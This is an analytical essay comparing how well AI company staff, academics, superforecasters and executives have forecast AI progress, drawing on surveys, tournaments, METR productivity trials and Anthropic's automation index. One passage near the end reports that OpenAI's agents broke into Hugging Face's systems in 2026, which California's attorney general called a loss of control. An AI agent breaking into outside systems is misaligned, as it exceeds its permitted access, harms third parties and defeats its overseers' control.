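The best direct comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed a fixed group of experts monthly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel (LEAP) had 339 experts in four groups. The researchers pay experts $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts, and decide in advance how to judge each answer.

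| Group | Experts | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, and others including PhD students and postdocs |
| Industry | 76 | 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, the rest mostly from other companies |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors |
| Policy experts | 119 | Mostly staff of think tanks and research institutes such as RAND and Brookings |

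Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of four professional groups on 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons. They found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%). At the threshold they used, about 20 would appear by chance even if all four groups held the same views. They conclude that the professions do not differ systematically, which casts doubt on the idea that company employees are more optimistic than the others.

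The 32 apparent differences aren't clear evidence of a real one, because the comparisons aren't independent. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, and a group that happens to be optimistic about 2027 will usually be optimistic about 2030 too. Chance would rarely produce as many as 32 false positives if the comparisons were independent, but here false positives come in clusters.

With about 70 people in most of the groups, these tests could easily miss a moderate gap, so they aren't clear evidence that there is no difference, either. They can detect larger gaps, since the panel's 60 superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts (though that test had the advantage of pooling all the experts). For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.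 If computer scientists and industry researchers were that far apart on many questions, Murphy and colleagues would probably have found a difference.

The experts disagreed, but job category explained little of the disagreement. A quarter predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while another quarter predicted a tenth or less.

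None of this settles what frontier staff think. People at the leading AI developers were 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited but only 8% of those who took part. Giving their answers more weight left the headline results unchanged, but weighting can't recover the opinions of people who declined. The tests for differences between groups used unweighted answers. Three-quarters of the industry group worked outside the five leading companies in the table, so the group's results could mask a different view among frontier staff, as could the results for company researchers in the London survey.

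One of the panel's headline figures is open to dispute. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. They report that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

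But the question asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, which is different from the scenario's probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still predict that 20% of her colleagues will call it rapid, because people judge the same events differently. Her answer would raise the reported chance of rapid progress, even though she is sure it won't happen. Murphy and colleagues sometimes describe the question as asking for a probability, and some respondents may have read it that way, so the average probably mixes the two kinds of answer.

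The slow scenario is also vague. The paper describes it once as a plateau near current abilities and elsewhere as AI becoming a widely useful assistant that doesn't transform society. Someone who expects stagnation and someone who expects steady, useful improvement could both choose it. These problems affect the percentages more than the comparison between professions, since every group answered the same question.

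### Executives and the certainty trough

Most of the panel's experts expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies did, and this gap was much larger than the gaps between the panel's own groups. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

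Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare such statements directly with their forecasts. Their summary, that company leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, doesn't fit all of their quotations. They quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in August 2025 that AGI might arrive in five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035.

Still, executives often sound surer than researchers. One possible explanation comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the people around American nuclear missiles and their guidance systems. Those who produced the evidence about accuracy knew how messy it was and had doubts. People one step away, who were committed to the missiles and relied on that evidence without producing it, were the surest. Further out, critics and supporters of rival weapons were doubtful again. MacKenzie called the dip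 in uncertainty between the two doubtful groups the certainty trough.

This could happen at an AI company. A researcher who runs the experiments knows that a new method failed four times before it worked, and that it worked only on short tasks. Her manager hears that it works. The chief executive hears that the company has solved the problem, and tells investors. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. If the theory is right, the researcher's account is a better guide to how strong the evidence is than the chief executive's, even though both have the same employer.

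Some academics are in MacKenzie's certainty trough too. A professor who has read that language models can't plan, and repeats it in lectures without having tested a recent model, may be surer of it than the people who ran the tests. Researchers who have built their careers on another approach to AI are further from the work on language models, and MacKenzie's theory would predict that they doubt the models whether or not the doubt is justified.

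There is little evidence that AI research follows this pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and say that their survey supports the idea, but they don't report how certain researchers are at different distances from the work. The 2025 interviews are partly evidence against it, because the scientists closest to frontier models were more likely than academics to think the path was clear. But those scientists may have been sure only of the direction. The company scientist who thought that a model with excellent coding skills would need little more to do AI research also told Field and colleagues that what comes after self-improving AI was like an "event horizon", impossible to see beyond. A speaker's distance from the experiments may still matter, but a job title is only a rough guide to it, since some executives, such as Hassabis, are researchers themselves.

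### Researchers who changed employer

One former company employee told Field and colleagues that the arguments against further progress had turned out to be false. This is weak evidence against pay being the main reason company researchers are optimistic, since optimism caused by pay should fade after they leave.

The best-known researchers to leave industry labs are Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had changed his mind while still at Google, and there is no sign that leaving changed his views. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. If Google's interests had influenced what he said before then, they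 probably kept him from warning about AI sooner.

LeCun argued against relying on ever larger language models while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them. At the end of 2025 he left to start AMI Labs, which develops world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He still makes the same argument, but it now helps him attract investors. Someone who first heard it in 2026 might dismiss it as advertising for his start-up. This is a selection effect, though, because he already held the view and it led him to start the company. He did have a professional stake in the argument at Meta too, since he was already working on alternatives to language models there.

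Neither man is typical, because both were famous enough to contradict their employers and wealthy enough to quit, unlike a junior engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares she would lose by resigning. People who leave also differ from those who stay. Some leave because they lose faith in the work, and others because its success alarms them.

A better test would be to ask ordinary researchers the same questions before and after they change jobs. Murphy and colleagues already record where their panel members work when they enrol, and plan to repeat earlier questions from the second year. If they also tracked job changes, they could see whether opinions change when researchers change employers. Gathering enough cases would take time, though. If one in twenty of the 339 experts moved between a company and a university each year, that would be about 17 people a year, counting moves in both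 directions.

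## Whose forecasts have come true?

Surveys of what researchers expect don't show how accurate those expectations are. Several teams have checked forecasts about AI against what happened, comparing experts with superforecasters, the public and simple trend lines. Their main results don't score company researchers and academics separately, so they can't show which group forecasts better. They do show how far the forecasts of experts of all kinds have been off, and in which direction.

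### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast unless events will settle the question and the forecaster has given a probability. "AI will soon be brilliant at mathematics" fails on both counts. "There is an 8.6% chance that AI will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025" passes. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters commonly use the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

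Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave them 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Lower scores are better, so both groups did very badly. If no system had managed it, both would have scored below 0.01.

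Under this rule, forecasters worsen their expected score by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes something is 70% likely and reports a probability q can expect a score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². The best (lowest) expected score is 0.21, when q is 0.7. If she reports 100% to sound bold, her expected score rises to 0.30.

A score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because events that a careful forecaster rightly considered unlikely sometimes happen. A fair comparison requires both sides to answer the same large set of questions.

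Most statements about AGI fail these tests. Speakers seldom give probabilities, and many of their dates are still years away. Once a date arrives, people may disagree about whether a system qualifies. To compare 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Stuart Armstrong first had to reduce each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that predicted dates differ by a century or so. Many of them must therefore be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones.

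### A finding that rested on a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 others. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

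The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, not whether the person making it was an expert. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appear in both the supposed expert and non-expert groups.

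Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Neither analysis measured accuracy, since many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The 2012 paper therefore does not prove that AI experts forecast no better than amateurs. Its comparison went wrong, and even if both groups had given identical dates, that would have shown only that they agreed.

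A poll from 1973 offers a better test because its deadlines have passed. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Kaj Sotala's behalf, reports the answers that the British AI researcher Donald Michie collected from 63 experts. One expected AI at the level of an adult human within 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. By 1993, 17 of them had been proved wrong. The 50-year deadline passed in 2023, and if AI had not reached adult level by then, 37 of the 63 were too early. The other 26 were right to expect a long wait. Newspaper predictions from the same period would probably make the field look worse, because experts who volunteer a date in public may be bolder than those who answer a poll.

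### Hubert Dreyfus and the chess programs

The best-known critic of AI in the 1960s was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He argued that programs that followed explicit rules did well on simple problems and then stalled. In his view, people see at once what matters in a situation, while such programs have to search through possibilities, which multiply as problems become more realistic. He compared the early successes to climbing a tree and calling it progress towards the moon.

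Much of Dreyfus's critique held up. Programs built on explicit rules made slow progress in translation and in recognising objects, and the later breakthroughs came largely from neural networks that learn from examples. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) include the critique among the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and conclude from these cases that experts are generally overconfident.

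Dreyfus was less accurate about chess. He had mocked the weakness of chess programs, and in 1967 one called Mac Hack beat him. He replied, fairly, that he had only described the programs of the time, but he continued to doubt that programs could reach the highest level without something like human intuition. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play the same way.

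The optimists did no better at predicting the date. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 29 years longer than that. Neither man had a product to sell. Simon was a professor, and Newell worked for RAND, which later paid for Dreyfus's critique. A reader in 1965 who judged forecasts by affiliation would have learned almost nothing about whom to believe.

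### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither group changed the other's views much.

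By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
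|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average Brier score, treating each as yes-or-no | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to all four questions would have scored 0.25, better than both groups. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but the questions covered the same technology over the same three years, so they are hardly separate tests. Anyone who generally expected fast progress would have done well on all of them.

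The climate forecasts are a reason not to credit the experts with special insight. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. People who choose to work on a technology probably tend to believe in it, and in these years that belief happened to make the experts less wrong than the superforecasters about AI and more wrong about climate.

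Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but individually they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a reader would have gained more by combining many forecasts than by working out which group to trust.

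The institute's summary doesn't divide the experts by employer.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, has already made one forecast that was clearly too low. In November and December 2025, its members forecast AI's best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so the best score for 2026 can't be lower than that. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

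According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, these percentages come from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four models had earlier solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI systems had collectively solved. Luck could also have played a part. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in twenty, and the question counts the best result from any model. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this result alone doesn't show by how much.

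Panel members also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to look for the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics. It could do the same for employers.

People who followed AI more closely expected faster progress. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people through social media, a mailing list and their own networks. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had been 2%. OpenAI reported 24% for o3, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

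Other forecasts in the survey were less clearly too low. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the best system had scored 24.5% and students 72.4%. Respondents expected AI to close most of that gap. By April 2025 it had covered about half the distance to the median forecast, with two-thirds of the year left. People who answer a survey like this because they follow AI news are a selected group, and their optimistic forecasts were more accurate than the cautious ones from LEAP's expert panel. Binksmith and colleagues compared respondents by experience in AI and by how dangerous they thought it was, but not by employer.

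A company can also make a forecast about itself impossible to settle. Respondents to the survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks in four categories. OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025, after two of the questions had been resolved. The other two, on persuasion and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, can no longer be resolved.

### When everyone expected a speed-up

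Experts underestimated AI's test scores, but they overestimated how much it would help programmers in a trial run by METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

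| Who estimated | Number of people | Expected effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 34 | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts | 54 | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before the tasks | 16 | 24% shorter |
| The developers, after the study | 16 | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | | 19% longer |

Becker and colleagues had told the outside experts about the design and the projects, and paid them more for more accurate answers. The machine-learning experts included both staff of frontier developers and academics from leading universities, but the paper reports only their pooled forecast, so readers can't compare the two. As a group, the machine-learning experts were no closer than the economists, and both groups missed by nearly 60 percentage points.

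The developers were also wrong about work they had just finished. With AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. Perhaps the work felt faster because it took less effort. They did have some idea of where AI helped, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected the biggest gains.

The result applies to a narrow setting. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so they had a lot of knowledge that the AI lacked. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues warned that results could easily differ with newer models or less familiar projects.

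METR's second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, suggests that newer models did speed developers up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The experiment missed many of the cases where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger.

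Other methods have given larger estimates, but they have weaknesses too. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that they finished the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher who ran the analysis called this a soft upper bound, because people choose to use AI where it helps most, and doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't make a person ten times as productive.

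In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR suspects that they had the 2025 trial in mind, in which people felt faster but worked more slowly. Here the employer did make a visible difference, because its staff had learned about errors in their own field. Nobody knows whether their caution made them more accurate, because there is nothing to check these self-reports against.

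By late 2026 METR had found a way to study how much AI helps developers even though they refused to work without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compared one model with another, it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

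METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, much of which the company did not allow METR to publish. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

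The 2025 forecasts were still wrong, because they were about particular developers using the tools available that spring. But anyone who concluded from the trial that AI coding tools were useless would have been wrong within a year or so. The forecasters may have been right that AI would speed up programming but expected it too soon.

### Four public predictions

Company leaders and prominent critics rarely enter forecasting tournaments, but they make many public predictions. Four often-cited examples show how hard these predictions are to score.

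| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Almost certainly wrong for software in general |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong by most researchers' standards |
| Yann LeCun, Meta and New York University | Models trained on text never learn a simple fact of physics | None | Wrong about his example |
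| Gary Marcus, emeritus at New York University | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right by most researchers' standards |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". He didn't specify whose code. In February 2026 Becker and colleagues put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4%. That leaves out other AI tools and any use developers didn't record, but the total was surely nowhere near 90% in September 2025, when the six months ended. Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. But Anthropic later put the AI-written share of its own approved code at "over 80%" for May 2026.

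Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". On New Year's Day 2025 Marcus, a cognitive scientist, predicted that "we will not see artificial general intelligence this year". Neither included a test for deciding whether he was right, but only 22.3% of researchers in Cybernews's October 2026 poll thought that AGI already existed, and being smarter than every human is a higher bar. If Musk's forecast is counted as wrong, his Brier score is 0.30 if "probably" meant 55% and 0.49 if it meant 70%.

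LeCun made his claim in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By 2023 OpenAI's chatbots could say what happens to the object. Even if they had only picked up the answer from something people had written, that would mean the information was in text. A prediction that something will never happen can be disproved at any time but never confirmed. LeCun's broader argument, that text alone can't give a machine a reliable grasp of the physical world, could still be right.

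This table doesn't support a conclusion about institutions. All three people with company jobs were wrong, and Marcus, who didn't have one, was right. But LeCun expected too little of AI, while Amodei and Musk expected too much, so working for a company can't have biased them all in the same direction. LeCun was also a professor and could equally be counted as an academic. The predictions also differed in difficulty. Hardly anyone expected AGI in 2025, so Marcus earned little credit for ruling it out, and this was one of 25 predictions he published that day.

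Whoever compiles a list of predictions can decide the result by choosing which ones to include. A fair comparison would take every dated prediction from a fixed group of people over a fixed period, and have judges decide which came true without seeing the names. Even then, the results would describe famous people who enjoy making predictions, and they may have little in common with their employers' ordinary researchers.

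### From benchmarks to AGI

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is some reason to trust a forecaster's date for AGI, because both depend on how fast AI improves. People who have repeatedly underestimated that pace may well have placed AGI too late. By this argument, we should move their AGI dates somewhat earlier because of the misses on MATH, the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro.

The METR trial shows why the adjustment should be modest. Experts underestimated how well AI would do in tests, but in the trial they overestimated how useful it would be at work. Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems with answers that a computer can check, while a job also involves unwritten knowledge and colleagues who reject work that technically passes. Suppose one forecaster predicts every benchmark score correctly for five years but assumes that AGI will follow within a year of high scores.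 Another forecaster who always guesses the scores too low, but understands how slowly good scores turn into useful work, might predict the date of AGI more accurately.

In the persuasion tournament, participants who forecast short-run questions more accurately were no more or less worried about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero. This result concerns estimates of danger, not dates, and accuracy on 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, is a limited measure of skill at forecasting AI.

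A more direct test will come in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. Because AGI has no agreed definition, the tournament's organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the evidence will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, which will barely help settle which group was the better judge.

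## What do company researchers know that outsiders do not?

Staff at frontier developers could deserve extra weight even without a proven record of better forecasts, because they see several kinds of evidence before others do.

| What staff see first | How long the lead lasts | How an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Usually weeks or months, longer if the company never releases the full version | Early tests by outside evaluators, then the release |
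| Large training runs | Months, sometimes more than a year | Press leaks, or an expected model that fails to appear |
| Failed experiments | Often years, since nobody has to publish them | Former staff, or repeating the experiment |
| Internal productivity data | Until the company publishes them | Company reports, and evaluators working inside the company |

These durations are rough, because companies seldom announce when a model finished training or an experiment failed.

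### Models in use before release

OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other changes to GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, as Field and colleagues note, so its staff knew what the model could do half a year before the public did. In 2026 some outsiders also had early access to a new model. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to a third party's notes, titled *Epoch AI*, on the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks).

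Anthropic announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and within about two months people without access to it had public evidence of a change. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model came out. Other AI tools may have contributed to the increase.

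Some internal uses are easier to miss. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this use.

Company researchers can keep their lead even after a model is released. Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research, so an academic who judged progress in automated research by that model might underestimate it. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use. If they are right, outsiders will fall further behind in what they know about the ability that matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

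### How much is a few months' lead worth?

The case for trusting insiders begins with how long academic research takes. An academic can usually test a model only after its release, and then needs months to run and publish the study. By then the company has a better model, and its staff know which of the reported weaknesses it no longer has. They have also seen failed experiments that never became papers. Academics are therefore always working from outdated evidence, which will make them too pessimistic while AI is improving quickly.

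Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor rejected this argument in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University and well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. They accept that company staff see unreleased models first, but they think this puts staff ahead by "at most a few months", because several companies are close to the frontier and some release models that anyone can run. A lead that short matters little in a three-year forecast. They also think that universities have as much technical expertise as companies, and that extrapolating a trend requires little of it. Business decisions and public tolerance matter at least as much. The industry was too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade, partly because of such factors.

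Narayanan and colleagues concluded that insiders were guessing like everyone else. Their main example was the industry's change of mind about scaling. Company leaders had assured the public that bigger models would keep bringing progress for years. Then, in late 2024, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and prominent insiders began to talk about new methods instead. But staff at these companies probably knew about the disappointing training runs before reporters did. If so, insiders had real knowledge that the public didn't hear about.

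Events since then support parts of both arguments. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Gary Marcus told the *New Yorker* that AI didn't seem to be getting much better, and Wilkins reported in *Long Way to The Top* that progress was slowing to a crawl. Progress didn't slow to a crawl, but a lack of access doesn't explain the mistake, because GPT-5 and METR's measurements of the trend were both public.

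Narayanan and colleagues did better with public information alone. In 2024, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often performed badly as agents. The group argued in its essay that the causes looked fairly easy to fix, and that fixing them might let AI build complete apps from a prompt. In a later experiment by Kapoor and others, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. Missed predictions by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk fit the group's low opinion of company leaders, though leaders are a different group from research staff. Narayanan and colleagues admit that nobody has checked insiders' predictions systematically, and they call for a study covering ten years.

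The essay's claims about safety have held up worst. It argued that people overestimate what companies know, especially about safety, and that whistleblowers had mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else. By 2026 there was more for insiders to know. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. If the number is even roughly right, staff knew of dozens of failures that outsiders could not have taken into account.

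Seeing new models a few months early also helps a forecaster more when the trend is changing. Suppose the length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling every seven months, and a professor and a company scientist both forecast three years ahead. If that trend continues, a four-month head start shows the scientist only about half a doubling of the five they are forecasting, which hardly matters. But if she sees signs in her company's unreleased models that the doubling time has fallen to four months, she will forecast a 512-fold increase over the three years, while the professor still forecasts a 35-fold one. She would be inferring the new trend from one or two models, though, and could easily mistake a lucky jump for a lasting change.

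### Anthropic's automation index

Internal productivity data can be hard to interpret even after a company publishes them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, since AI may write longer programs, or tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand.

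In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models graded the work from internal records, including Slack messages. They put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and over 90% at AL3 or above. They put none of it at AL5.

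Outsiders can't see the records, so they can't tell how often the grading models confused collaborating with leading. Suppose Claude really led 15% of the work and collaborated on another 75%. If the graders wrongly counted 15% of the collaborative work as led by Claude, the index would be 26%. This kind of error is less likely to explain the rise since February, because graders with the same error rate would have reported well over 1% then too, unless Claude hardly collaborated on anything that month. This assumes that Anthropic used the same graders and similar records for both months, which outsiders can't check either. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risks.

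Even if the 26% is exactly right, it doesn't determine how much faster the research goes. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times.

If Claude also halved the time needed for the other 64% of the work, on which it collaborates, the speed-up would be

1 / (0.10 + 0.64/2) = 2.4 times.

Both sums treat the index as a share of working time.

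In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In October, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because AI's share alone would raise the pace to only about 1.8 times its old level. So Anthropic could truthfully report eight times as much code, a quarter of its research led by AI, and less than a doubling of pace due to AI. Someone who heard only the code figure would probably imagine much faster progress.

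Company researchers can also have less evidence than outsiders assume. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees' experience of using the model at work is some evidence, but many people outside the company had used it too.

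### An outside test of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested automated research without any company's internal data. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing power. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

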